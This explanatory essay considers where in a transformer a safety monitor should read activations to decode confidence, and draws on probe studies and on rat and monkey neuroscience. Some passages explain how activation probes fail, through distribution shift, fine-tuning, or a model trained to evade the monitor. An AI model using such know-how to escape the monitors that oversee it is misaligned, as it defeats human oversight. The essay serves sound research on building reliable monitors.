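# Where in a network a monitor should look, and why location matters for oversight

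## What a monitor reads, and what it means to decode confidence

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that watches a model and flags outputs or internal states that need attention. Many monitors read only the text of the user's request, the model's reply, and any reasoning the model wrote in between. Others read the model's internal activity, which consists of the numbers a language model computes to produce each word. These numbers can contain information that doesn't appear in the text, and reading them takes little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, has 62 layers, each of which outputs 5,376 numbers for every word or word fragment. That is about 333,000 numbers per word or fragment, and whoever builds the monitor has to choose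 which of them it reads.

Where a monitor looks limits what it can find. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, argue that the point of observation determines whether an estimator can recover a given property, and how well. They report that no earlier survey of uncertainty methods had sorted them by where in the computation they look. Confidence, a system's estimate of the probability that its own answer or choice is correct, is a good property to study because researchers have located it in the brains of animals as well as in language models. Reading it well would also be useful, because a monitor could then pass doubtful answers to a person for checking.

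### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step looks back over the text so far, weighs the tokens by relevance and brings in a mixture of information from them. A feed-forward step then transforms the result, working on each token separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

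vector after layer 20 = vector after layer 19 + attention update + feed-forward update

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this equation out for every layer and shows that the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that depth have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream because, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

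A location in a transformer has two coordinates, a layer and a token position. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and then starts a new line. Attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at "Australia" can hold only what the model can already predict about the answer. The vector at "Sydney" holds the answer itself, mixed with anything the model has computed about it. At the line break, the answer is complete and the layers can gather information from all of it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a confidence signal at this position in Gemma, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

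Depth matters as much as position. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) always read the final token of a statement and varied the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, they could tell true from false statements about cities in early to middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic equations became readable only much later. Because the stream is a sum, whatever layer 10 writes stays in the vector until a later layer cancels it, so a signal readable at layer 30 may come from an earlier layer.

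### Linear probes and how to score them

The usual instrument for reading a location is a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts one property from a network's internal activity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. In the linear version the formula is

score = w·h + b

where h is the vector at the chosen location, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the products. With an invented vector of only two numbers, h = (1.0, 0.4), weights w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns that into a probability of 0.75.

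To train a probe for confidence, a researcher has the model answer a few thousand questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and records h at the same location each time. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the probe gives right answers high probabilities and wrong answers low ones. The model's own weights don't change. Details vary; Poulis and colleagues, for example, subtract the average vector first and leave out b. A probe with thousands of weights and only thousands of examples can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so it should be judged by its score on questions left out of training.

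That score is usually the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In an invented example, three correct answers have scores of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.3, and three wrong ones have scores of 0.8, −0.4 and −1.5. The correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, all except 0.3 against 0.8, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

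AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A probe that assigned 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, even though every answer it gave a 98 per cent chance of being correct would be wrong. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes sensitivity from calibration. Confidence is sensitive if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibrated if, for example, answers held with 75 per cent confidence are right 75 per cent of the time. In the paper's example, an older model, GPT-3.5, answered multiple-choice questions with confidence that had an AUROC of 0.778 but was well above its actual accuracy.

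### Confidence in an answer and uncertainty about the world

Confidence is always about something, and much confusion comes from not saying what. *Confidence as Bayesian Probability* (Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen, 2015) gives the example of a viewer who must say whether a line tilts clockwise or counter-clockwise. The eyes supply a range of possible angles. If the range runs from 10 to 60 degrees clockwise, the viewer has a poor idea of the angle but can still be sure that the answer is "clockwise". If it runs from half a degree on one side of vertical to half a degree on the other, the viewer knows the angle almost exactly but can only guess the direction. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) accordingly reserves "certainty" for beliefs about things such as the angle, and "confidence" for beliefs about one's own decision.

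For language models, Liang and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the spread of the model's predictions and "confidence" for its belief that a prediction is correct, which can be checked against the truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has very little spread, so a monitor that read the spread would pass that answer. Only something closer to confidence in this strict sense could catch it. The field uses both terms loosely, though (Meyniel and colleagues treat them as simple inverses), so it helps to check what label a given probe was trained on.

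### First-order and second-order confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares possible sources of such an estimate in a simple task, where a person says whether a pattern is moving left or right. The true value is −1 for left and +1 for right. The brain receives a noisy sample, X_act, from a bell curve centred on the true value, and the person answers "right" if the sample is above zero. With a noise level (standard deviation) of 1, the person is correct about 84 per cent of the time.

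In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same sample that produced the choice. If X_act is 0.3, the probability of rightward motion is 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or 0.65, so the person answers "right" with confidence 0.65. If X_act is −0.3, the probability of rightward motion is 0.35, so the person answers "left", again with confidence 0.65. Because the person always chooses the more probable of the two options, confidence can never drop below 0.5, so the person can be unsure of an answer but can't conclude that they have just made a mistake.

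In a second-order account, the evaluation has its own sample, X_conf, which may share some but not all of its noise with X_act. In the simplest case, the two samples share no noise and have the same noise level. If the person answers "right" and X_conf is −1.5, which points left, the answer itself now counts as evidence. Because the person is correct 84 per cent of the time, it makes rightward motion about 5.3 times as likely as leftward. The new sample is much stronger evidence for leftward motion, with right-to-left odds of e^−3, or 0.05 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.26 to 1, a confidence of 0.21, so the person has grounds to say "that was wrong". Mild disagreement is not enough, since an X_conf of −0.5 gives a confidence of 0.66. As the two samples become identical, the account reduces to the first-order case and error detection disappears.

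Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model falls between these accounts. In it, evidence keeps arriving after the choice and is added to what had already accumulated. This model also allows confidence below 0.5, and they class it as a special case of the second-order model. Error detection therefore requires confidence to draw on information that the choice did not use. People evidently have access to such information. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes an experiment in which subjects moved a handle towards one of two targets to report the direction of moving dots. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, yet some subjects switched targets mid-movement, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

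In a language model, the counterpart of X_act is the probability the model gave to the tokens it produced. In their work on error correction, Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model that always picks the most probable token has, by construction, given its choice the highest probability, so that probability is no basis for preferring another token. This is true, but a low token probability can still serve as a warning to a monitor. Until recently, it was unclear whether language models have any second-order confidence. Steyvers and Peters thought they might not form a separate self-evaluation unless a prompt asked for one.

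### Present, decodable, used

The claim that "layer 20 represents confidence" may mean that information about confidence is present in that layer, that a probe can decode it, or that the model uses it. Each of these meanings requires different evidence.

The prompt and the model's fixed weights determine everything the layers compute, so in a sense all the information is present before the first layer runs, but not in a form anyone can read off. Decodability depends on the form the information takes. If an answer is right whenever two particular numbers in the vector have the same sign and wrong whenever their signs differ, the information is fully present, but no linear probe can extract it, because no single weighted sum separates the two cases. A more flexible probe could, but the more flexible the probe, the less clear it is whether the network or the probe computed the property.

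Information can also be easy to decode but unused by the network, or used but hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image-processing transformers that count objects. At the final layer, probes could read the count very well from the positions that showed the objects, but replacing the vectors there didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar point about a well-known truth probe. The study split the probe's direction into many finer features, removed selected ones and checked whether the model's true/false judgements changed. A feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to its effect on those judgements. Selecting features by both alignment and how strongly they were active flipped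 the judgements 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

To find out what a system uses, one has to change something inside it and watch the behaviour. In brains, the main method is inactivation, in which an experimenter temporarily silences a patch of tissue or compares animals and patients who have damage there with those who don't. Fleming's review collects studies in which disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, changed confidence in humans and monkeys but not their performance on the task. This selectivity matters because if performance had suffered too, the region might only have been supplying evidence for the choice.

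Ablation is the nearest equivalent in a network. The experimenter replaces the vector at one location with an uninformative one, commonly an average over many trials. If the behaviour changes, it depended on that vector. In patching, the experimenter first corrupts the input, for instance by blanking out the answer so that the model can no longer assess it, and then restores the original vector at a single location. If the original behaviour returns, restoring that vector was sufficient. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the vector, such as the one from low-confidence to high-confidence cases, and checks whether the model's stated confidence rises.

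Kumaran and colleagues applied all of these in their study of verbal confidence. They also added a swap, which replaces a vector from a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question. The question and answer stay the same, so they can't explain any drop in stated confidence that follows.

Tests such as patching and ablation can give different results. In their error-correction study, Kumaran and colleagues found a location where patching restored the model's ability to spot errors but ablation had no effect, presumably because a neighbouring token carried the same information. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a signal. Steering can instead overstate a signal's importance, because steering strongly enough along a direction can change the output even if that direction matters little in ordinary operation.

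### Two probes with the same score

An invented example shows why this matters even to someone who only wants a working monitor. A model answers 100 history questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 chemistry questions, 10 of them correctly. A researcher trains one probe at layer 5 and another at layer 20 to predict which answers are right. The layer-5 probe detects only the topic, so it gives every history answer a high score and every chemistry answer a low one. The layer-20 probe detects some trace of whether the answer fits the question, and it gives a high score to 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, whatever the topic.

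The two probes are indistinguishable on these data, before the questions change. If we pair a right answer with a wrong one at random, either probe gives the right answer a high score and the wrong answer a low one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs. Another 18 per cent are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

| Right answers, out of 100 per topic | Layer-5 probe (topic) | Layer-20 probe (fit) |
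|---|---|---|
| Training data: history 90, chemistry 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harder history, easier chemistry: 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Obscure history, basic chemistry: 10 and 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the topic probe is worse than useless because it systematically scores wrong answers higher than right ones. Scoring the history questions separately would have exposed this, because the probe gives every answer within a topic the same score, making every pair a tie. Testing on held-out training data would not have exposed it, because the held-out questions have the same mix of topics.

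Poulis and colleagues found something very similar in practice. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 got the answers almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while those from the middle layers still worked. The early probes had apparently learned a pattern that holds only for sentences without a "not". The method for choosing a layer therefore matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the earliest layer that reaches the best score on held-out training data, which is a middle layer for most probes. In the invented example, the same rule would break the tie in favour of layer 5.

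Reading a deeper layer does not necessarily solve the problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests at the first, middle and last layers. All did very well on familiar data but much worse, by similar amounts, on unfamiliar data. Probes in the same study also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). If the training data let a probe succeed by relying on vocabulary, it may do so at any depth.

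Three things can make a monitor less reliable in use. The first is distribution shift, when the data a probe meets, such as a new set of questions, differs from the data it was trained on. The second is fine-tuning, or further training of the model, which changes the vectors the probe reads. A frozen probe, which has not been updated, applies its old weights to the new vectors, while a refitted probe is retrained on the changed model. The third is adversarial pressure. A user may search for activity that the probe misreads, or a training process may push the model toward such activity by rewarding it for escaping the monitor.

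A signal that the model uses is plausibly more robust to all of this, because it is hard to alter the signal without changing the behaviour that depends on it. But a model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour, so it could lose the one the probe reads and still behave the same way.

### Why a brain region is not a layer

Tests of whether a network uses the information decoded from it have a longer history in animals than in language models, but "where" means something different in the two cases. The layers of a transformer run in a fixed order. Barez and colleagues describe the computation as a directed graph without cycles, so within one forward pass, layer 30 receives input from layer 29 and can send nothing back. A later layer can affect an earlier one only through the text, when the model appends a token and later positions attend to earlier ones. Brain regions are anatomical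 structures, and they exchange signals in both directions for as long as a decision lasts. Even a small circuit can contain loops. Meyniel and colleagues describe a standard model of choice in which two pools of neurons, one for each option, inhibit each other until one wins. Such a circuit has no single moment at which it finishes computing and sends its result upward.

The interventions differ for the same reason. Silencing a brain region removes its activity for the whole trial, before and after the choice, along with everything it would have sent elsewhere. Ablating one vector at one layer removes a single step at a single token, and other positions may still hold what it contained. The measurements differ too, because a probe receives every number in the vector while an electrode records only the neurons near its tip. So a finding about a region such as the orbitofrontal cortex, just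 above the eyes, can't show that a monitor should read layer 30. It can show whether behaviour depends on the place where confidence is easiest to read, and the same question applies to networks.

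## Rats: a region needed to report confidence but not to decide

Rats can't put their confidence into words, so experimenters need to measure a behaviour that depends on it. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) measured how long rats would wait for a drink. When the researchers silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting time became a much worse predictor of whether they had chosen correctly.

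### The waiting-time task

A thirsty rat pokes its snout into a central port and smells a mixture of two odours, which are mirror-image forms of the same molecule. The left port is correct if the first odour dominates, and the right port is correct if the second does. An 80:20 mixture is easy, 56:44 is hard, and at 50:50 the rat can only guess.

When a rat chooses correctly, water arrives after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. Nothing happens after a wrong choice, so a rat that has waited 3 seconds can't tell whether it chose wrongly or the water is late. It can leave at any time and start another trial. The researchers withheld the water on 10 to 15 per cent of correct trials, because its arrival would have ended the wait and hidden how long the rat was prepared to stay.

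This design gives a choice and a measure of confidence on the same trial. In an opt-out task, an animal can instead decline to choose and take a small guaranteed reward. Lak and colleagues object that the animal may opt out because its attention has lapsed, without assessing its chances.

They also worked out how long an ideal rat should wait. Each moment without water makes it likelier that the choice was wrong, and the rat should leave once staying promises less than it could earn by moving on. With the logarithm split into two terms, their formula is

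waiting time = τ × ln[C/(1 − C)] + τ × ln[(1 − κτ)/(κτ)]

where C is the rat's confidence when it reaches the port, τ is 1.5 seconds (a constant that sets how quickly long delays become rare), and κ is the average number of rewards per second over the session. Suppose the rat earns one reward every 7.5 seconds, so that κτ is 0.2. If it is 90 per cent confident it should wait 5.4 seconds, and if it is 60 per cent confident, 2.7 seconds. Either way, it leaves when the chance that water is still coming has dropped to 20 per cent.

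Confidence appears only in the formula's first term, and the value of moving on appears only in the second. A rat that became impatient would therefore shorten all its waits by about the same amount, while a rat that lost access to its confidence would wait about equally long after right and wrong choices. Much as the formula predicts, the ten rats in the experiment performed at chance on the trials with the shortest waits and nearly perfectly on those with the longest.

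### Why difficulty alone can't explain the pattern

Better evidence of confidence comes from comparing how long rats wait after right and wrong choices on the same mixture. Longer waits after easy mixtures would not be enough, since a rat could learn that some smells usually lead to water.

In the model that Lak and colleagues fitted, the rat perceives the true mixture plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. It chooses according to which side of 50:50 the perceived mixture falls on, and its confidence increases with the distance from 50:50. Noise of that size implies the following averages.

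| Mixture | Correct choices | Distance from 50:50 when correct | Distance from 50:50 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 14 points | 14 points |
| 56:44 | 63% | 17 points | 12 points |
| 60:40 | 71% | 19 points | 11 points |
| 80:20 | 95% | 32 points | 7 points |

As the mixture gets easier, confidence rises after correct choices and falls after wrong ones. A rat gets an 80:20 mixture wrong only when noise shifts its perception by more than 30 points in the wrong direction. Noise that large is rare and is seldom much larger, so the perceived mixture is usually just on the wrong side of 50:50. A signal that tracked only difficulty would have the same value in the last two columns. The rats' waiting times diverged as the model predicts, and *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* (Li and Wang, 2021) lists this divergence among the typical features of confidence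 in humans and animals.

Members of the same team had already found such a signal in the brain. In 2008 they reported recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats classifying odours. The firing of many of these neurons closely matched the predictions of confidence models. According to Yeung and Summerfield, firing after the choice but before the outcome differed between correct and wrong choices even when the difficulty was the same, and the rat's recent rewards did not explain the difference. Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco (2010) note in *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* that the rats could abandon a trial while waiting for the outcome, and did so more often after a wrong choice.

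Such a signal can be simple to compute. Yeung and Summerfield describe a model that explains the firing, in which evidence for each option accumulates in a separate tally and the first tally to reach a threshold determines the choice. Confidence is the gap between the two tallies at that moment. If the threshold is 10 and the losing tally is 2, the gap is 8 and the choice is probably right. If the losing tally is 9, the gap is only 1 and the other option nearly won. Errors on easy mixtures tend to have small gaps, because the correct option has strong evidence even when it loses. In Li and Wang's simulation of a similar circuit, the difference in firing between the two competing groups of neurons reproduced the typical pattern of confidence, but their total firing did not.

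Li and Wang point out that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more when the rat is less certain. A linear probe can still use those neurons to decode confidence by giving them negative weights. The recordings therefore established that confidence can be decoded from this region, but not that the rat uses that information.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

To test whether the rats used this region, Lak and colleagues implanted thin tubes in nine trained rats and infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. On alternate days, as a control, the rats received salt water or no injection. The main analysis covers the four rats in which at least three of the four tubes reached the intended part of the region, the lateral and ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex. These four completed 11,106 trials under muscimol and 24,032 control trials.

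Silencing produced no detectable change in accuracy, either in any single rat or in the group. The group's average waiting time didn't change either, although one of the four rats did show a difference. But the rats waited less after correct choices and longer after wrong ones, so the two kinds of trial became harder to tell apart by waiting time.

The researchers summarised this with a confidence-reporting index, which measures how well waiting time indicates whether the choice was correct. The index is an AUROC rescaled so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5. It dropped significantly in all four rats (p < 0.01 in each) and across the group (p < 0.05). The paper shows the size of these changes only in its graphs, where the link between waiting and accuracy is weaker under muscimol.

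With only four animals, the experiment could have missed a change in accuracy. In two other rats with misplaced tubes, muscimol also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and their accuracy fell, so the task could reveal a loss of accuracy. In three more, the tubes lay outside the target region and the drug affected neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting, which makes it unlikely that the surgery or the drug itself caused the effect on waiting.

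So the rats needed this region to adjust how long they waited according to their confidence, but not to make a choice they had practised for weeks. A system can therefore keep doing its task well while its reports of confidence get worse, and someone who checked only its answers would not notice.

The result concerns where confidence is handled and leaves open whether confidence draws on different evidence from the choice. In the model that fits the rats' behaviour, a single noisy percept determines both. The model is therefore a first-order account, even though the rats needed a separate region to express their confidence.

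### Does the region compute confidence or only act on it?

Lak and colleagues think the regions responsible for the perceptual decision probably compute choice and confidence together, then relay the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. The orbitofrontal cortex's role might then be to turn that estimate into a decision about how long to wait.

Other work makes this plausible, because the orbitofrontal cortex also affects waiting and timing in tasks that don't involve judging one's own choice. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* cites evidence that activating neurons there helps animals wait for a delayed reward, and that damaging or silencing the region makes them worse at it. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, eight mice stopped adjusting their response timing to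 the context after researchers infused muscimol into the region.

The unchanged average wait rules out the simplest version of this reply, that silencing merely makes rats impatient. Impatience would also have shortened the waits after wrong choices, but those got longer. However, we can't tell from the average wait whether the rats lost their estimate of confidence or still had it but couldn't convert it into a waiting time. In either case, it would make sense to wait about as long as usual on every trial, which is roughly what the rats did.

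*Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence* (Costa, 2014), by the second author of the inactivation study, describes a variant of the task with larger rewards at one port. The rats chose that port more often but waited no longer there than at the other one. Costa's model combines a confidence estimate biased by reward with an unbiased one, and the two have opposing effects, so the equal waits don't necessarily show that waiting depends only on the chance of being right.

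Whether a region computes confidence or receives it from elsewhere matters less for monitoring than for neuroscience, because a faithful copy is as informative as the original. But damage or training could alter the copy and leave the original intact. A monitor reading the copy would then be wrong even though the information it needed was still available elsewhere.

### The same neurons for smell and sound

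A signal that appeared only in tasks with odours and waiting could be specific to smell or to waiting. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020) recorded from rats that made some choices by smell and others by sound. They found single neurons that encoded confidence whichever sense the rat used.

The activity of these neurons also predicted how much time the rat invested in the current trial and how it updated its choices from one trial to the next. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* (Lak, Hueske and colleagues, 2020) reports that rewards tend to sway a rat's later choices when it was unsure of the choice that was rewarded. If the neurons encoded only an instruction to keep waiting, it would be surprising for them to carry information about the next choice. Still, this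 is a correlation, and a waiting plan derived from confidence would also correlate with anything else that depends on confidence.

This generality matters when choosing where to put a probe, because nobody can train one on every kind of question it will be used on. A probe that had learned which odour mixtures usually lead to a reward would be useless when the task switched to sounds, just as the topic probe in the earlier example failed when the questions changed. If the same neurons respond to confidence in the same way for both senses, weights fitted on smell trials have a good chance of ranking sound trials correctly.

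The condition "in the same way" matters because a neuron could fire more when the rat was confident about a smell and less when it was confident about a sound. A probe could then decode confidence from that neuron in either task, but a probe trained on smells would get the sounds backwards. The direct test is therefore to train a probe on one task and score it on the other without refitting. Success with a separate probe for each task is much weaker evidence.

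### Is the orbitofrontal cortex the only such region?

Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, adapted the waiting task to vision. Rats saw a striped pattern partly hidden by noise, touched one side of a screen to indicate whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical, and then waited for a sugar pellet or started again. The researchers silenced either the anterior cingulate cortex, in the middle of the frontal lobe, or the basolateral amygdala, a deeper structure involved in learning about rewards. They used a virus to give neurons an engineered receptor, so that an injected drug would inhibit only those neurons. Seven rats had the receptor in the cingulate and eight in the amygdala. Another 16 received a virus that did not add the receptor.

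| Region silenced | Accuracy of choices | Average wait | Link between waiting and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex (Lak and colleagues) | No detectable change | No detectable change | Weaker |
| Anterior cingulate cortex (Stolyarova and colleagues) | No detectable change | 3.5 seconds longer | Weaker |
| Basolateral amygdala (Stolyarova and colleagues) | No detectable change | 4.6 seconds shorter | No detectable change |

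The amygdala result looks like the impatience described earlier. Waits shortened by a similar amount whether the stripes were clear or faint, and they still reflected how well the rat had done. An experimenter who looked only at average waiting time would have concluded that the amygdala matters more for confidence than the orbitofrontal cortex. A large effect on the behaviour used to report confidence is therefore poor evidence that a region carries confidence. Better evidence is a weaker link between the reported confidence and whether the rat was right.

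By that standard, the anterior cingulate cortex resembles the orbitofrontal cortex. When it was silenced, the rats' waiting times barely increased as the stripes became clearer. Metacognitive efficiency also fell significantly. This measures how well waiting times separate right from wrong choices, given how good the rat is at the task. The two regions are similar enough that Stolyarova and colleagues doubt whether any one part of the frontal cortex specialises in confidence.

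They also tested whether confidence affected learning. They chose pairs of patterns that a rat classified equally well but waited for unequally long, then reversed the rule linking stripes to sides and no longer let the rats cut a wait short. Rats trained with the higher-confidence pattern learned the new rule faster, and silencing the cingulate abolished this advantage, which suggests that the region does more than convert confidence into waiting. But silencing the amygdala also abolished the advantage, even though those rats' waiting times still reflected their accuracy. A behaviour can therefore stop benefiting from confidence even when the animal still has it.

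The visual task complicates the comparison because rats waited longer when the stripes were clearer even after wrong choices, the opposite of the pattern in the odour task. Stolyarova and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the divergence between right and wrong choices disappears under some conditions, and note that they varied the overall contrast of the image as well as the strength of the stripes relative to the noise. A rat that can tell an image is clear may reasonably feel surer of its answer even when that answer is wrong. The divergence is therefore good evidence of confidence where it occurs, but its absence doesn't rule confidence out. At any given clarity, the rats still waited longer after correct choices than after wrong ones.

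The two experiments used different senses and silenced neurons in different ways, so they don't show whether a rat needs both regions for the same judgement. It might if the regions form a chain, because silencing any one of them would then disrupt the report. Such a chain might also include the ventral striatum, well below the cortex, where Costa recorded neurons whose activity soon after the choice correlated with both confidence and waiting time.

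## Monkeys: confidence in the neurons that form the decision

In rats, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted reports of confidence but left choices intact. Recordings from monkeys show a closer link between confidence and choice. Some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain that helps plan eye movements, fire more and more as the animal works towards a choice. Their activity also indicates how likely the choice is to be right.

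### The moving dots and the sure bet

A monkey watches a patch of flickering dots. Some drift together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random. The task gets harder as the percentage that drift together, called the coherence, falls. The direction is obvious at 51.2 per cent and hard to see at 3.2 per cent. The monkey answers by looking at a target on one side and gets juice if it is correct.

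Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, added an option that let the monkey avoid the risk of answering wrongly. The dots appeared for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, and the monkey then had to wait more than a second before answering. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared during the wait. Looking at it always earned juice, but only about 80 per cent as much as a correct answer. If we ignore the short time-out after errors, a monkey would get the most juice by taking this sure bet whenever its confidence was below about 0.8. The monkey couldn't know in advance whether the sure bet would be offered, so it had to judge the dots' direction on every trial.

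The two monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every combination of strength and duration, they were also more accurate when they had declined the sure bet than when it had not been available. Learning which displays were hard would not explain this difference, so they must have been opting out of trials on which they were especially likely to be wrong. The difference remained when the experimenters repeated identical dot patterns, so the monkeys were relying partly on something that varied inside them.

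### Intermediate firing before a sure bet

Each LIP neuron has a response field, the part of the screen it responds to. Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons while one of the two direction targets, say the left one, was in each neuron's response field. The neuron's firing rose when the monkey was going to choose left and fell when it was going to choose right. On trials where the monkey later took the sure bet, the firing rate was intermediate even before the sure-bet target appeared.

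Firing rates on sure-bet trials varied much less than they would have if their intermediate average had come from mixing trials with high firing and trials with low firing. The closer a neuron's firing was to the middle on a given trial, the more likely the monkey was to take the sure bet. This held after the researchers subtracted the average response to each motion strength and direction, so difficulty alone can't explain it. They also recorded 19 neurons whose response fields covered the place where the sure target would appear. Before the target appeared, these neurons carried no information about whether the monkey would take it, which is evidence against the idea that an unsure monkey was already attending to that spot.

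If a neuron's firing rate is high when the monkey is sure of left, low when it is sure of right, and in between when it is unsure, a linear probe can't read confidence from that neuron alone across all trials, because confidence is high at both ends of the range. Separate probes fitted to left-choice and right-choice trials could read it.

Kiani and Shadlen explain the results with a running total of evidence, which determines both the choice and the confidence once elapsed time is taken into account. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao later fitted a model of this kind to the monkeys' behaviour, in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence and its deviations from accuracy* (2021). In convenient units, with the noise in each sample and the prior spread of motion strengths both set to 1, their formula becomes

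confidence = Φ(S/√(t + 1))

where S is the size of the total, t is the number of samples, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A total of 3 after three samples gives a confidence of 0.93. The same total after eight samples gives only 0.84, because slow progress suggests that the motion is weak.

This is a first-order account, and Kiani and Shadlen conclude that their task requires no separate metacognitive process. Yeung and Summerfield are less sure, noting that firing during the wait independently influenced the choice of the sure bet, so the evidence behind confidence may not come only from the viewing period. They add that LIP activity drops sharply once the eyes move, so it is unclear whether it could support a judgement made later.

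### A signal that disappears in the average

The running-total account has trouble explaining confidence when the monkey may answer as soon as it is ready. The average firing of the neurons for the chosen target then reaches about the same level just before the eye movement, whether the motion was strong or weak and the decision fast or slow. If the winning total is always at the threshold, it can't be used to estimate how likely the choice is to be right. Many models therefore base confidence on the losing total, as in the race between two tallies described earlier for rats.

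Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this idea in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex* (2025). They reanalysed recordings already used in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), a study of how LIP represents accumulating evidence. Two monkeys had completed 17,826 trials over eight sessions while electrodes recorded between 54 and 203 neurons at once. From these, the researchers selected the 152 neurons (19 per session on average) that stayed active in a separate task while the monkey remembered a target on the left and prepared to look at it.

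The researchers then trained a logistic decoder to predict whether each choice was correct from each neuron's spike count between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. This is the same kind of linear probe as in the first section, applied to spike counts instead of a network's activations. They fitted separate decoders for each session and for left and right choices, and scored every trial with a decoder that had not been trained on it.

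The decoder's AUROC was 0.72 for left choices, when these neurons represented the winning total. It did significantly worse on right choices, when the same neurons represented the losing total, which is the opposite of what the race account predicts.

LIP helps plan eye movements, so the decoder might have been detecting a difference in how the monkey moved its eyes when unsure. To test this, Zylberberg and Shadlen trained another decoder on gaze position just before and just after the movement. Its AUROC was only 0.57.

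The neurons can carry this information despite their constant average because they differ from one another. The researchers sorted them into three groups by how their firing varied with motion strength, decision time and choice. Group 1 fired more after strong motion and quick decisions, group 2 hardly changed, and group 3 fired more after slow decisions. With invented firing rates and groups of equal size, the effect on the average looks like this:

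| Spikes per second | Strong motion, quick choice | Weak motion, slow choice |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of all three | 20 | 20 |
| Group 1 minus group 3 | 20 | −20 |

The average is the same in both columns, but a decoder can easily tell them apart by giving group 1 a positive weight and group 3 a negative one. In the real data, a decoder that received only the averages of group 1 and group 3 on each trial did about as well as one that received every neuron separately. A decoder that received only the average of all the neurons did poorly. The groups are a convenience, since the neurons vary along a continuum, but the sorting was fairly stable. When the researchers sorted the neurons once using odd-numbered trials and once using even-numbered trials, 89 per cent landed in the same group both times.

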